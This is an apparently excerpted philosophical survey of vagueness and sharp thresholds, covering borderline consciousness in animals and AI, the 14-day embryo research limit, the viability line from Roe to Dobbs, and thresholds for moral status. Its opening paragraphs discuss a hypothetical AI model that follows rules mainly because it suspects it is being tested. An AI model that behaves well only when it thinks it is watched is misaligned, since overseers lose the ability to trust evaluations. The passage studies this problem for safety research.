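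It can be hard to tell whether a problem in a model has been fixed or only appears to have been. Suppose that one model breaks the rules in 30% of test scenarios and its successor does so in only 3%, and that the successor suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios. The drop looks like the kind of correction between models that Barak hopes for, but the successor may be following the rules only because it suspects a test.

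A model that suspects a test may behave no better than it would have otherwise. Researchers can check this by comparing its behaviour with and without the suspicion, but a model that nearly always suspects a test provides few cases without it. If it suspected a test in 950 of 1,000 scenarios, only 50 would be free of suspicion. At a violation rate of 3%, one or two of those 50 would include a violation, which is far too few to show whether the rate differs.

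This would be a measurable version of the problem with Bob's trial as mayor. It would weaken the claim that failures will stay visible as models improve, on which Barak's case depends, but it would not show that the successor was hiding anything. Researchers who noticed the suspicion while models were still too weak to take over could work on finding tests that a model cannot tell from real use, or other evidence about its aims that does not depend on fooling it. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the opportunity to take over the world is the hardest thing to fake.

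## Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Calling a word vague is usually an uncontroversial answer to a puzzle about gradual change, but philosophers dispute whether "conscious" is vague. Many think that a creature either has experiences or has none, even though brains change gradually during evolution, in the womb and while falling asleep. The dispute matters in practice because many people think that moral status depends on consciousness.

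A being is conscious, in the sense at issue, if there is something it is like to be that being. The pain someone feels when she pinches her hand is conscious, while the processes that keep her balanced as she walks are usually not. An experience can have vague contents without being a borderline case of consciousness. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles and still definitely be having an experience. The dispute is about cases in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is any experience at all.

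### Four options

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, points out that there are only four possible views about which things are conscious:

- Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
- Everything is conscious, including electrons (panpsychism).
- Some things are conscious, and a sharp boundary separates them from the rest. One species of toad might just barely have what it takes while a nearly identical species lacks it.
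- Some things are conscious, and there are borderline cases. Dogs are conscious and sponges are not, but jellyfish or perhaps lizards may be in between.

He defends the fourth view and argues that the two extreme views still face the choice between a sharp boundary and borderline cases. A panpsychist has to say which combinations of particles are conscious, unless every scattered collection counts, even one made up of an electron in London and another on the moon. An eliminativist usually objects to a particular idea of consciousness, for example as something immaterial. She will still want a word for what waking people have and people in dreamless sleep lack, and that word must have either a sharp boundary or borderline cases.

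Schwitzgebel's main argument for borderline cases is that consciousness probably depends on something that comes in degrees, as baldness depends on hair. According to global workspace theory, probably the leading scientific theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. But there is no obvious answer to how widely the brain must broadcast it, or for how long. Snails and jellyfish also use nerve signals to coordinate their whole bodies. Other theories tie consciousness to flexible learning or to representing one's own mental states, and animals have these abilities to different degrees. The leading theories give consciousness no all-or-nothing basis like that of an electron in a hydrogen atom, which is either in its lowest orbital or not (leaving aside quantum superposition).

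### Whether consciousness could appear all at once

Consciousness might begin abruptly at some point in a gradual series, such as when a brain's workspace reaches a certain size. Water similarly stays liquid as it cools, then freezes.

Schwitzgebel replies that even water does not freeze instantly, so anyone who thinks borderline consciousness is impossible even for a millisecond needs a boundary sharper than that of any ordinary brain process. He also points out that many properties of water change together when it freezes. For example, it becomes solid enough to cut into blocks and hard enough to bruise a toe. If consciousness arrived like that, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change at the same moment.

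People can wake up gradually, but waking is not the start of consciousness, because people have experiences in dreams. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks change at different times, and some patients seem to remain conscious. There is no known moment in fetal development when everything changes at once, and animals' abilities form something close to a continuum.

Someone could answer that consciousness begins abruptly while nothing else changes much. Consciousness would then have little to do with the brain processes that are supposed to produce it, or with the behaviour that is our evidence for it. It would also make almost no difference to what anyone does.

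Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical in the human brain, as the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene holds, and denies only that every transition is perfectly sharp. One gradual transition would therefore be enough to support his view, while an opponent who says that borderline cases never occur has to rule out every possible one.

The boundary between being conscious and not being conscious could be sharp even if the difference across it is small. Having one cent is different from having no money, although one cent buys almost nothing. Similarly, someone's visual field might shrink to a single grey dot before the dot disappears. If consciousness starts with so little, we should not expect much else to change at the same moment.

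It is hard to find a creature that experiences only the dot. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than that. The same goes for ants and snails. The simplest possible experience seems to need the simplest possible senses, and similar reasoning led the philosopher David Chalmers to consider thermostats, which register only whether a room is too cold. Attributing experience to thermostats is close to panpsychism.

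### The case that consciousness is on or off

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light. A light can be bright or dim, but if it gives off any glow, it is on. Simon agrees that experiences can be more or less intense. He denies that it can ever be vague whether a creature is having any. His argument has four steps:

1. Every borderline case of a word has a description that can show a fully competent speaker what makes it a borderline case. For "tall", "5 feet 10 inches" does this in a roomful of ordinary-sized European men.
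2. We can conceive of zombies, beings physically just like conscious people but with no experiences. No purely physical description could therefore show that a creature is a borderline case of "conscious", since the same description might fit a zombie, which is clearly not conscious.
3. Descriptions of drifting off to sleep, or of sounds so faint that the listener is unsure whether she heard them, do not show it either. They fit equally well with an exact cut-off that nobody can find.
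4. Therefore "conscious" has no borderline cases.

The conclusion depends on whether zombies are conceivable, which is controversial. Simon also allows an exception. If matter has an inner nature that physics does not describe, as Russellian monism holds, then people who understood that nature might be able to recognise borderline cases.

Michael Antony had argued earlier that people who understand a vague word can conceive of a series from clear cases to clear non-cases in which some feature changes gradually. For "bald", the feature is the amount of hair. Antony thinks there is no such feature for consciousness. Having a point of view does not qualify, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of active neurons does vary gradually, but the ordinary concept of consciousness leaves open whether neurons have anything to do with it. Simon thinks Antony's test is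 too strict and might wrongly exclude words that plainly are vague.

In a 2021 book, Michael Tye accepts both that consciousness must be vague if it is physical and that it cannot be vague. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he avoids the contradiction by denying that consciousness begins anywhere. He holds that the most basic particles already have a simple form of it without content, which he calls consciousness*. A larger thing gets it from its parts when they form representations that are ready to guide action, as they do in humans but not in rocks or trees. Tye compares this to a play, whose elegance may or may not follow from the elegance of each act.

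The reviewer objects that the problem comes back at this step, since Tye admits that it can be vague whether parts form the right kind of representation. If a sharp cut-off is too arbitrary for a theory that equates consciousness with some brain process, it is just as arbitrary for a theory about when particles pass on their consciousness*. The objection seems right, because even if every electron has consciousness*, we still need to know whether a jellyfish as a whole has it.

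### From "we cannot conceive it" to "it does not exist"

Schwitzgebel agrees that borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. If we try to imagine a snail's half-experience, we end up imagining either a faint experience or none. But he thinks the attempt is bound to fail even if borderline cases exist, because imagining what a state is like means imagining it as definitely like something, which a borderline state is not. Similarly, someone who looks through a filter that shows only clearly bald men will see no borderline cases of baldness, but she should not conclude that there are none.

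The review of Tye's book makes a similar point using Thomas Nagel's distinction between two ways of imagining a mental state. We can imagine a state from the inside by putting ourselves into a similar one. Doing this with a borderline state would at best produce a borderline experience, which could hardly serve as a clear example. We can also imagine a state from the outside by thinking of a brain in which information is only partly available. This is easy, but the state will seem like a borderline case of consciousness only to someone who does not already assume that consciousness is sharp.

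The assumption could be mistaken, as intuitions about other boundaries have been. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that a sharp line divided living things from everything else. It turned out that gold and lead are sharply distinct, and that the boundary of life is closer to a gradual one. Tye rejects the comparison with life. He says biologists could give up the idea of a vital force and still accept that living things exist, but a similar change in our concept of consciousness would mean that nobody had ever felt anything. The reviewer answers that it might mean only that people had wrongly linked their feelings to something non-physical.

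Simon's argument needs a separate answer because it does not rest on a simple failure of imagination. Its first step is plausible for "tall" because every competent speaker knows that tallness depends on height, but nobody yet knows what consciousness depends on. Speakers in 1750 could not have recognised a description of a virus as a borderline case of life, even though viruses may have been borderline cases all along. Simon allows that the rules for using "conscious" may have features that nobody yet understands. If so, our present inability to describe a borderline case of consciousness is weak evidence that there are none.

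This would be stronger evidence if we had no other reason to expect borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel concedes. His case therefore depends heavily on his own argument for them, and a gradual basis is not enough to establish them. Height varies continuously, but "taller than 185 cm" has no borderline cases. Similarly, "conscious" might apply to exactly those workspaces that are larger than some precise size. Schwitzgebel answers that if something important happens at that size, there should be signs of it, and if nothing does, there is no reason to care about that size rather than nearby ones.

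The same question arises for any property with a gradual basis. Anyone who says the property has a sharp boundary should explain what changes there, or why the boundary is sharp although nothing else changes. Those who think it has borderline cases should give a reason to believe that no such change occurs. An epistemicist, who thinks even "green" has a hidden sharp boundary, can accept Schwitzgebel's main point by saying that "conscious" has the same unremarkable kind of boundary.

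Schwitzgebel's argument also assumes that consciousness arises from ordinary physical or functional processes. A philosopher who is more confident that consciousness has no borderline cases than that this assumption is true can reject the assumption. Philip Goff adopted panpsychism partly for this reason.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In 1996 Chalmers used a series of small steps to argue that a conscious being could be made of silicon. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024) sets out the steps. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has silicon chips that do exactly what Dave's neurons do. Suppose that Robot has no experiences because silicon is the wrong material. Now imagine a series of people between the two, each with one more neuron than the last replaced by a chip that does the same job. They all act and speak like Dave, but consciousness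 has to disappear somewhere in the series.

Chalmers considers two ways consciousness could disappear along the series of replacements from Dave to Robot. A single replacement could turn a vivid experience into none. He rejects this because nature has no such jumps elsewhere, and because any place for the jump would be arbitrary. Or experience could fade. Joe, halfway along the series, would then see a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. Yet Joe would sincerely insist that his experience was vivid. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational being whose mind works normally could be so wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that Robot is conscious.

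A sorites argument for the same conclusion would be simpler: Dave is conscious, and replacing one neuron never removes consciousness, so Robot is conscious. It would be worthless because, like the heap argument, it works equally well in reverse. Chalmers does not use the second premise. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that one replacement could extinguish an experience that was already very faint.

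Mogensen nevertheless thinks that vagueness provides a third possibility. Suppose that consciousness is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. Chips keep the pattern going, but as they replace more of the neurons it becomes less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity. To take invented figures, suppose there are three acceptable ways to make "brain activity" precise, which require at least 30%, 50% and 70% of the original neurons:

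| Neurons left | Does the person have Dave's vivid experience? |
|---|---|
| 80% | Yes, on all three |
| 40% | Neither true nor false (yes on one, no on two) |
| 20% | No, on all three |

Nobody in this series has a faded experience, so nobody is wrong about having one. It is also not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience, although supervaluationists still have to say that replacing some neuron did.

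Epistemicists have to say that one particular replacement ends a vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. Suppose he writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until there is no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence, it describes the socks as bright yellow. In the same way, the brain activity that carries an experience might degrade while the experience stays vivid until it ends.

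The weakest part of Mogensen's reply concerns the order of replacement. If engineers first replaced all the neurons that handle vision, we might expect the person at that stage to hear the game but see nothing, while insisting that he could see it perfectly well. That would be at least as bizarre as Joe's mistake. To avoid this result, Mogensen has to hold that each part of the brain's activity is conscious only as part of the whole pattern, so that vision cannot drop out alone. This view would help explain why experiences come bound together, and Chalmers accepts a similar one with some caveats, but Mogensen says he goes back and forth on whether to believe it. He claims only to have weakened Chalmers's argument, and he leaves open how much less confident people should be that AI could be conscious.

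If Mogensen's reply succeeds, it shows that a biological theory of consciousness can survive Chalmers's argument. It does not show that Robot is unconscious, because the theory still needs support of its own. In a blog post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that the burden of proof falls on people who think that two systems could learn, talk and plan equally well yet differ in consciousness because of their materials. He and Jeremy Pober have also argued that it would be strange if, among all the sophisticated species that have probably evolved in the universe, only those made like us were conscious. Their argument leaves uncertain whether computer chips are a suitable material.

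### AI systems that may be neither conscious nor unconscious

Schwitzgebel's *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (February 2026) extends his view to machines. In Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, information in the human brain either "ignites", becoming available to all the processes that might use it, or doesn't. Partial ignition is rare at most. But engineers have no compelling reason to build AI systems that way. A robot might send information about walking to one area and information about speech to another, with few connections between them. It could have many half-ignitions, or share so little information that it is unclear whether it has a workspace at all. Schwitzgebel suspects that borderline consciousness may also be common in humans, who would not notice it if memory and introspection make experiences seem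 more definite than they were.

Schwitzgebel thinks that most other theories of consciousness allow borderline cases at least as easily. The exception is integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how much the parts of a system causally affect one another. Its axioms require a sharp boundary, so the theory provides a positive argument for sharpness, but it also has a consequence that is hard to accept. On standard versions, adding one bit of information to a system's surroundings can make a large amount of consciousness appear or vanish, even if that bit is not currently affecting the system.

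It may also be unclear how many conscious beings a machine contains. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the answer need not be a definite whole number. They raise the possibility of 7/8 of a subject, and of an entity that is indeterminate between one subject and seventeen.

Schwitzgebel (2025) is more cautious in *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft from October 2025. He lists ten features that consciousness might necessarily have, including that every experience is definitely present or definitely absent. He argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can tell us which of the ten are necessary. We notice and remember only some of our experiences, and those may not be representative of the rest. Even if all human experiences were definite, AI systems built differently might have experiences that were not.

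These points weaken the case for a sharp boundary but do not establish that borderline cases exist. Schwitzgebel's revised manuscript, *AI and Consciousness* (2026), still allows that all ten features may turn out to be necessary. This is compatible with his 2023 argument, which concerns what people should conclude if they accept a broadly naturalistic theory, not what they can know about every possible mind.

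Uncertainty about whether an AI system is conscious is not evidence that the system is a borderline case. The 2026 manuscript cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. Much of the uncertainty is about which theory of consciousness is true. Suppose a computer clearly has a global workspace but is built from separable modules. It could be clearly conscious on a simple version of workspace theory but clearly not conscious as a whole on integrated information theory. Someone who cannot choose between the theories does not know whether the computer is conscious, but neither theory makes it a borderline case.

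David Papineau would disagree that there must be an answer here. He thinks the meaning of "conscious" doesn't determine which of several physical or functional properties it refers to. He compares it to a word for whale oil in a community that later gets a petroleum product with the same look and uses. There may be no answer to whether the old word covers the new product, even though nothing about the product is halfway between two things. Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is unsettled in this way, because he thinks it refers to one obvious property that pains, visual experiences and vivid thoughts share.

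Even if workspace theory were known to be true, it could leave some cases open. Researchers might learn exactly which of a robot's processes received a piece of information and find that about half of them did. There might then be nothing left to discover that would settle whether the robot was conscious of that information.

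## Legal lines in human development: embryos and abortion

A human being develops from a single cell into a newborn baby in about 38 weeks, with no obvious jump. Much of the debate about abortion and embryo research concerns when personhood begins, where a person is a being with a full right to life. The philosopher Justin McBrayer treats personhood as a moral category that need not match the biological category of human beings. Writers have placed the start of personhood at conception, quickening (when the woman first feels movement), viability (when the fetus could survive outside the womb), consciousness, birth and self-consciousness.

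### The continuity argument and the acorn

Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, described what she called the most common argument that a fetus is a person from conception. On this argument, human development is continuous from conception through birth into childhood, so choosing any later point as the start of personhood is arbitrary, and no good reason can be given for it. The fetus is therefore a person from conception, or at least we had better say that it is.

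Thomson replied that people could say similar things about the growth of an acorn into an oak tree, and it doesn't follow that acorns are oak trees. She was objecting to the form of the argument, which relies on the no-threshold inference.

As with heaps, the argument also works in the other direction. A pregnancy lasts about 266 days from fertilisation. Suppose that a newly fertilised egg is not a person, and that one more day of growth never turns a non-person into a person. After 266 steps, it follows that a newborn is not a person. An opponent of abortion will reject the first assumption, but she then needs a reason other than the smallness of the steps. A few philosophers do deny that newborns are persons. Michael Tooley does so because he thinks newborns have no sense of themselves as beings that last through time, a reason that does not depend on how gradually they develop.

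The small steps continue back past conception. A sperm entering an egg differs very little from the same sperm a moment earlier. An argument based only on small steps would therefore extend personhood back to the separate egg and sperm, which almost nobody accepts. Anyone who wants to draw the line at conception has to show that something important happens there.

Thomson thought the prospects for drawing a line in fetal development "look dim". She was inclined to accept that the fetus becomes a person well before birth, since by the tenth week it has a face, fingers and detectable brain activity, but she denied that it is a person from conception.

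Thomson argued that even a fetus with a right to life may have no right to use the woman's body. In her example, you wake up to find that your kidneys are keeping a famous violinist alive, and that he will die unless you stay connected to him for nine months. He is certainly a person, but Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself. If she is right, knowing when personhood begins would not be enough to settle the law on abortion.

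### A real change at fertilisation

The best case for drawing the line at conception does not depend on small steps. The philosophers Robert P. George and Patrick Lee make it in *Acorns and Embryos*, published in The New Atlantis as a reply to Michael Sandel, who had used the acorn comparison to defend research on embryos. They argue that a sperm and an egg are parts of two other organisms, and neither will grow into an adult by itself. Fertilisation produces a new and complete organism, which directs its own growth as long as it has nourishment and a suitable environment, so all later development is the growth of something that already exists.

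George and Lee hold that an adult has a right to life because she is a kind of being whose nature is to develop reason and free choice, and that she was already that kind of being as an embryo. They think the acorn comparison fails because we value oaks for features that acorns lack, such as size and grandeur. We therefore care more about a magnificent oak than about a sapling, but we do not think an adult's life matters more than a small child's because the adult is more impressive. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the value of embryos with the value of acorns. It does not answer Thomson's objection to the continuity argument, because she needed the acorn only to show that a continuous process can connect things of different kinds.

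Secular Pro-Life, a group that opposes abortion, says in *The Sorites Paradox as it Pertains to Personhood* that its concept of a person escapes the sorites paradox. George and Lee's version does escape it, because it never uses the step premise. They claim that one change is unlike all the others, and we can dispute that claim only by looking at fertilisation and at what gives a being a right to life.

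Fertilisation takes about a day, from the sperm's entry to the combining of the two sets of chromosomes. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), the original British Act of 1990 defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". The Act therefore had to add that its rules also cover an egg still in the process of fertilisation. So George and Lee's line has borderline cases, like the others, but this is a weak objection to it because a boundary can be blurred and still matter.

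Another objection is that an embryo can split into identical twins until about the fourteenth day, so some philosophers doubt that there is a single individual before then. George and Lee answer that a flatworm is a single individual even though cutting it can produce two living flatworms. Their answer seems right. The main disagreement is over whether a being that has never had any experience has a right to life just because it belongs to a kind that normally develops reason.

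George and Lee also argue that the right to life would be unequal if it depended on abilities people actually have, such as reasoning, because people who reason better should then have a stronger right. Kate Greasley, a legal philosopher, answers this in her 2017 book *Arguments about Abortion*. She holds that personhood emerges gradually during development, with no first moment, and that it is a "range property". Being inside a circle is a property of this kind, because all the points inside are equally inside, although some are closer to the centre. On her view, every human being past a minimum level of development is fully and equally a person, however much people's abilities vary above it.

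Greasley's critics ask why differences below the minimum should count when differences above it do not. Life Training Institute's *Book Review*, by an opponent of abortion, explains that she foresees a charge of circularity, since the moral reasons for treating everyone in the range as equals seem to assume that they are already equals. She appeals to "opacity respect", the idea that respecting people includes not inquiring into how well each of them reasons. This helps most with people clearly inside the range, because at its lower edge somebody has to look at development to decide who is inside.

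Greasley puts the legal line at birth. A baby born at 30 weeks is less developed than a fetus at 39 weeks, so birth is a poor measure of development, and the line has to be justified on other grounds. For example, everyone can tell when birth has happened, and from then on other people can care for the child without using the mother's body.

### Why fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend laws for IVF and for research on embryos. The committee's 1984 report proposed that nobody should be allowed to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990, and many other countries followed.

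The committee's report, in a passage that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes, described development as biologically continuous and found "no single identifiable stage" after which researchers should not keep an embryo alive. It still concluded that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The committee therefore needed reasons for having a limit, for putting it in a particular range, and for choosing one exact day within that range.

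The reasons for having a limit were largely about public trust. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, studied the committee's files after their release in 2016. By November 1983 the committee had counted eight letters supporting IVF, 123 opposing IVF or surrogacy, and 284 opposing experiments on embryos. Warnock had privately told officials that she had no objection to such experiments at any stage, but she recognised that public feeling was strong enough to require controls. Seven of the committee's sixteen members eventually dissented on embryo research. A limit also kept Parliament's debate focused on very early embryos and allowed ministers to answer fears about experiments on beings that could feel pain. A limit of 12 or 16 days would have served these purposes equally well.

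The range depended on biology. These were the main markers that the committee and its advisers considered:

| Days after fertilisation | Marker |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb |
| 11–12 | Implantation ends |
| 14–15 | The primitive streak appears, and twinning is no longer possible |
| 17 | Early development of the nervous system begins |
| 22–23 | The central nervous system begins to form |

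The primitive streak is a build-up of cells at one end of the disc from which the fetus will grow. Until it appears, nobody can tell whether the disc will produce one individual, two or none. The philosopher Ingmar Persson adds that many of the earlier cells form the placenta and the amniotic sac, so the embryo with a streak is the first thing that can develop only into a human being. He thinks the special value of human beings lies in mental powers that this embryo lacks, so he does not infer that it has a right to life.

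People who cared most about pain could accept a limit a few days before the nervous system starts to form. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days for this reason, and a Home Office inspector suggested 20. Nobody could have justified 60 days on these grounds, while a limit of five days would have ruled out research on implantation, when many pregnancies fail. Some of these reasons conflict, and a person who thinks that embryos have a right to life from conception will reject all of them. But they explain why people who wanted a compromise considered limits in the second and third weeks.

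The choice of exactly 14 was mostly a matter of convenience. Warnock explained that a limit set by a stage of development, or by the ability to feel pain, would be open to dispute, whereas a limit in days "is a simple matter of counting". In a 2008 interview she told Franklin that "the essential thing was to have a line". Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, remembered that the point about individuality had persuaded most members that 14 days was as good a cut-off as any. One of the committee's own papers had warned that such cut-offs were "somewhat arbitrary". BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* notes that Warnock denied that the choice was totally arbitrary, because the committee had taken biological stages into account. Both descriptions are correct, because there were reasons to prefer 14 days to 5 or 60 but no sufficient reason to prefer it to 13 or 15.

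Dave Archard, a philosopher who later chaired the Nuffield Council, distinguishes the complaint that people do not need any threshold from complaints about the threshold they chose. A critic of a voting age of 18 might say that another number, such as 17, would do just as well, or that 18 picks out the wrong thing because a different age better matches the ability to vote responsibly. We have a reason to move the line only if the number picks out the wrong thing.

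Parliament combined the biological marker with a count of days. Researchers may not keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, and the law assumes that it has appeared by the end of the fourteenth day. If the streak appeared on the eighth day, they would have to stop then. The count works as a proxy for the streak only in embryos that start from a fertilised egg. The lawyer Julian Hitchcock imagines scientists assembling stem cells into something like a four-day-old embryo. If the count started on the day of assembly, 14 days would take it to the equivalent of day 18, although an early streak should end the experiment sooner.

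British law protects embryos before the 14-day limit, since researchers need a licence to use an embryo of any age. The rule also requires researchers to destroy the embryo at 14 days, which would be odd if the embryo gained a right to life at that point. The rule makes more sense as a limit on what a regulator may permit.

### Proposals to move the limit

For decades the 14-day limit had almost no practical effect, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about nine days. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos for nearly 14 days and had to stop because of the limit. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It set no new limit, and called for public discussion and for specialist review of each project in countries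 where such research is legal.

Most proposals since then have been for a 28-day limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended this, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, and so did Britain's fertility regulator in 2024, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. Scientists know very little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when many congenital disorders begin, but from about day 28 they can study embryos lost in miscarriages. The argument for stopping there is that researchers should not use laboratory embryos to learn what they can learn another way. This argument supports a range around 28 days and does not depend on any change in the embryo. It would support an earlier limit if better samples from week three became available.

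Not all of the biological reasons would support a 28-day limit. Twinning is no longer possible by then, and the nervous system has begun to form. Anyone who wanted to stop before it began forming has a reason to object. Someone concerned only about actual pain has much less reason, because at four weeks the tube that will become the brain and spinal cord is only just closing.

In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a limit of 30 days. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed the proposal, provided there is strong oversight. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, objected that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She also asked whether the 14-day rule had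 ever been a moral constraint, since it hardly restricted scientists at first, and they called for an extension once keeping embryos alive for longer seemed feasible. The British limit is still 14 days, and only an Act of Parliament can change it.

Some opponents see the proposals as proof of a slippery slope. They predict that people who get used to 14 days will accept 28, and then something they would now find intolerable. Unlike a heap argument, this is a prediction about how attitudes will change. The evidence so far is mixed. Calls for change came soon after it became possible to break the limit, but Parliament has kept it for 36 years. A limit with a stated reason for its range is easier to defend against the next request than one that rests only on public unease.

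### Viability from Roe to Dobbs

Abortion laws affect a pregnant woman as well as a fetus, so the reasons for drawing a line differ from those for laboratory embryos. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that banned abortion except to save the woman's life. The Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, but also state interests in the woman's health and in potential life that grew as pregnancy went on. It therefore treated the three trimesters differently. According to an edited text from the National Constitution Center, the most critical line fell at roughly the end of the second trimester, when a fetus was thought to become viable. After that, states could ban abortion unless the woman's life or health was at risk.

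Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, had first drawn the line at the end of the first trimester. In a 1972 memo he told the other justices that this line was arbitrary, and that quickening or viability might be equally arbitrary. Mills, Davis and Osborne, in *Is Viability Dicta?*, discuss a later claim by Chief Justice John Roberts that Blackmun regarded the viability line as dicta, meaning remarks not needed to decide the case. The claim has some merit, because any line after the first weeks would have been enough to strike down the Texas law.

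*Roe* explained that a viable fetus can presumably live a meaningful life outside the womb. Critics answered that this defines viability but does not show why the state's interest should begin to prevail at that point. *A Moral Vindication of Roe v. Wade* offers a better defence of the overall scheme. If moral value accumulates during pregnancy, it makes sense for the state's powers to grow too. That supports stricter rules later in pregnancy, but it doesn't explain why the largest change should come at viability.

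In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) the Court dropped the trimester framework and kept viability as the line. Before viability, a state could regulate abortion but could not put a "substantial obstacle" in a woman's way. The three justices who wrote the main opinion relied heavily on precedent, but they also argued that a viable fetus has a realistic chance of a separate life, that no other line was more workable, and that a woman would have had time to decide by then. They accepted that courts, unlike legislatures, must justify lines that look arbitrary.

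Thomson's violinist argument suggests another reason to draw the line at viability. She defended a right to disconnect the violinist, not a right to ensure his death. Before viability, ending a pregnancy always ends the life of the fetus, but afterwards it need not. The difference is real and depends on the relation between two bodies, not on whether the fetus has become a person. This reasoning fits the law only partly, though, because it would support a woman's right to an early delivery after viability, whereas *Roe* and *Casey* let states make her continue the pregnancy.

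Viability is also not an exact point. In American hospitals in recent years, roughly one in ten babies born at 22 weeks survived, as did more than nine in ten born at 28 weeks. (Doctors count these weeks from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before conception.) A baby's chance of survival also depends on its weight and the hospital. In 1976 the Supreme Court refused to let lawmakers define viability as a set number of weeks, and left the judgement to doctors. Warnock preferred a number because it prevented disputes. The American rule followed actual viability more closely, but doctors had to decide the borderline cases.

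Mississippi later banned most abortions after 15 weeks, several weeks before viability (National Association of Attorneys General, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Org*). In *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court (2022) upheld the ban and overruled both earlier decisions. The majority objected that the Court in *Roe* "did not explain the basis for this line". The official summary, quoted in the Tennessee newspaper Baptist and Reflector, called the viability line "arbitrary" and said it had found little support among philosophers who defend a right to abortion.

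The majority's best argument against the viability line was that viability depends on medical technology and on where a woman is. A fetus in a large American city might be viable when an identical one in a remote part of a poor country is not, and the majority asked how the two could differ in moral status. This is a strong objection if viability is supposed to mark a change in the fetus itself, but a much weaker one if the line concerns what ending the pregnancy involves, because that does depend on the care available.

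Dissenting in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan defended viability as a balance between the woman's freedom and the state's interest in the life of the fetus, of the kind courts strike whenever values compete. The majority replied mainly that judges had no authority to strike this balance. It held that the Constitution does not protect abortion, so elected legislators should decide. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, it remains open whether viability is a sensible line.

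Chief Justice Roberts agreed that the Mississippi law should stand but would have ruled more narrowly. He wanted to drop the viability line and keep a right that lasts long enough to give a woman a reasonable opportunity to choose. This standard gives a reason to place the limit within a range but doesn't set an exact point. The majority objected that the Court would soon have to say how long was long enough.

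*Dobbs* removed the national line and let each state draw its own, provided only that legislators could have had a rational basis for the law. Mississippi's 15-week limit is no less arbitrary as an exact point than viability, since the ruling does not explain why the state should prefer 15 weeks to 14 or 16. By 2025, Texas and Louisiana had banned abortion at every stage, with narrow exceptions. Georgia and Florida had banned most abortions from about six weeks, when an ultrasound scan can usually detect cardiac activity, and North Carolina from 12 weeks. Voters in Michigan and Ohio had written viability into their state constitutions.

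## Animals, AI systems and the threshold for moral status

A being has moral status if others have moral obligations to it, or about it, for its own sake. Most people think that a dog has moral status and a stone has none, and that a human adult has a higher status than a dog. Philosophers disagree about which property determines moral status. Many who write about animals choose sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, while followers of Immanuel Kant choose autonomy or rational agency. Most of these properties come in degrees, so anyone who sets a threshold faces the question of why it shouldn't be slightly lower, as lawmakers do with embryos and fetuses.

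### The arbitrariness objection

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (Floris and Timmer 2025, *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*) raises an objection to any theory with a threshold. If moral status depends on a property P, measured from 0 to 10, and a being with 5 units of P has moral status while a being with 4.9 has none, there should be a reason why a tenth of a unit matters so much. Nobody seems to have such a reason, and the same problem arises wherever the line is drawn. The objection also applies to a line between a lower and a higher moral status.

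The arbitrariness objection is easy to confuse with two others. One is that P is the wrong property, as Peter Singer argues when he denies that belonging to the human species matters morally. The other asks why differences in P should count only below the line, as Kate Greasley's critics do about personhood. The arbitrariness objection would remain even if everyone agreed on both points.

Many philosophers, including Allen Buchanan, Ian Carter and Thomas Christiano, hold that the threshold is vague but not arbitrary, and that this vagueness is acceptable. Buchanan thinks the highest moral status depends on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. He grants that this capacity may have "a fuzzy lower boundary", but points out that some individuals uncontroversially have it.

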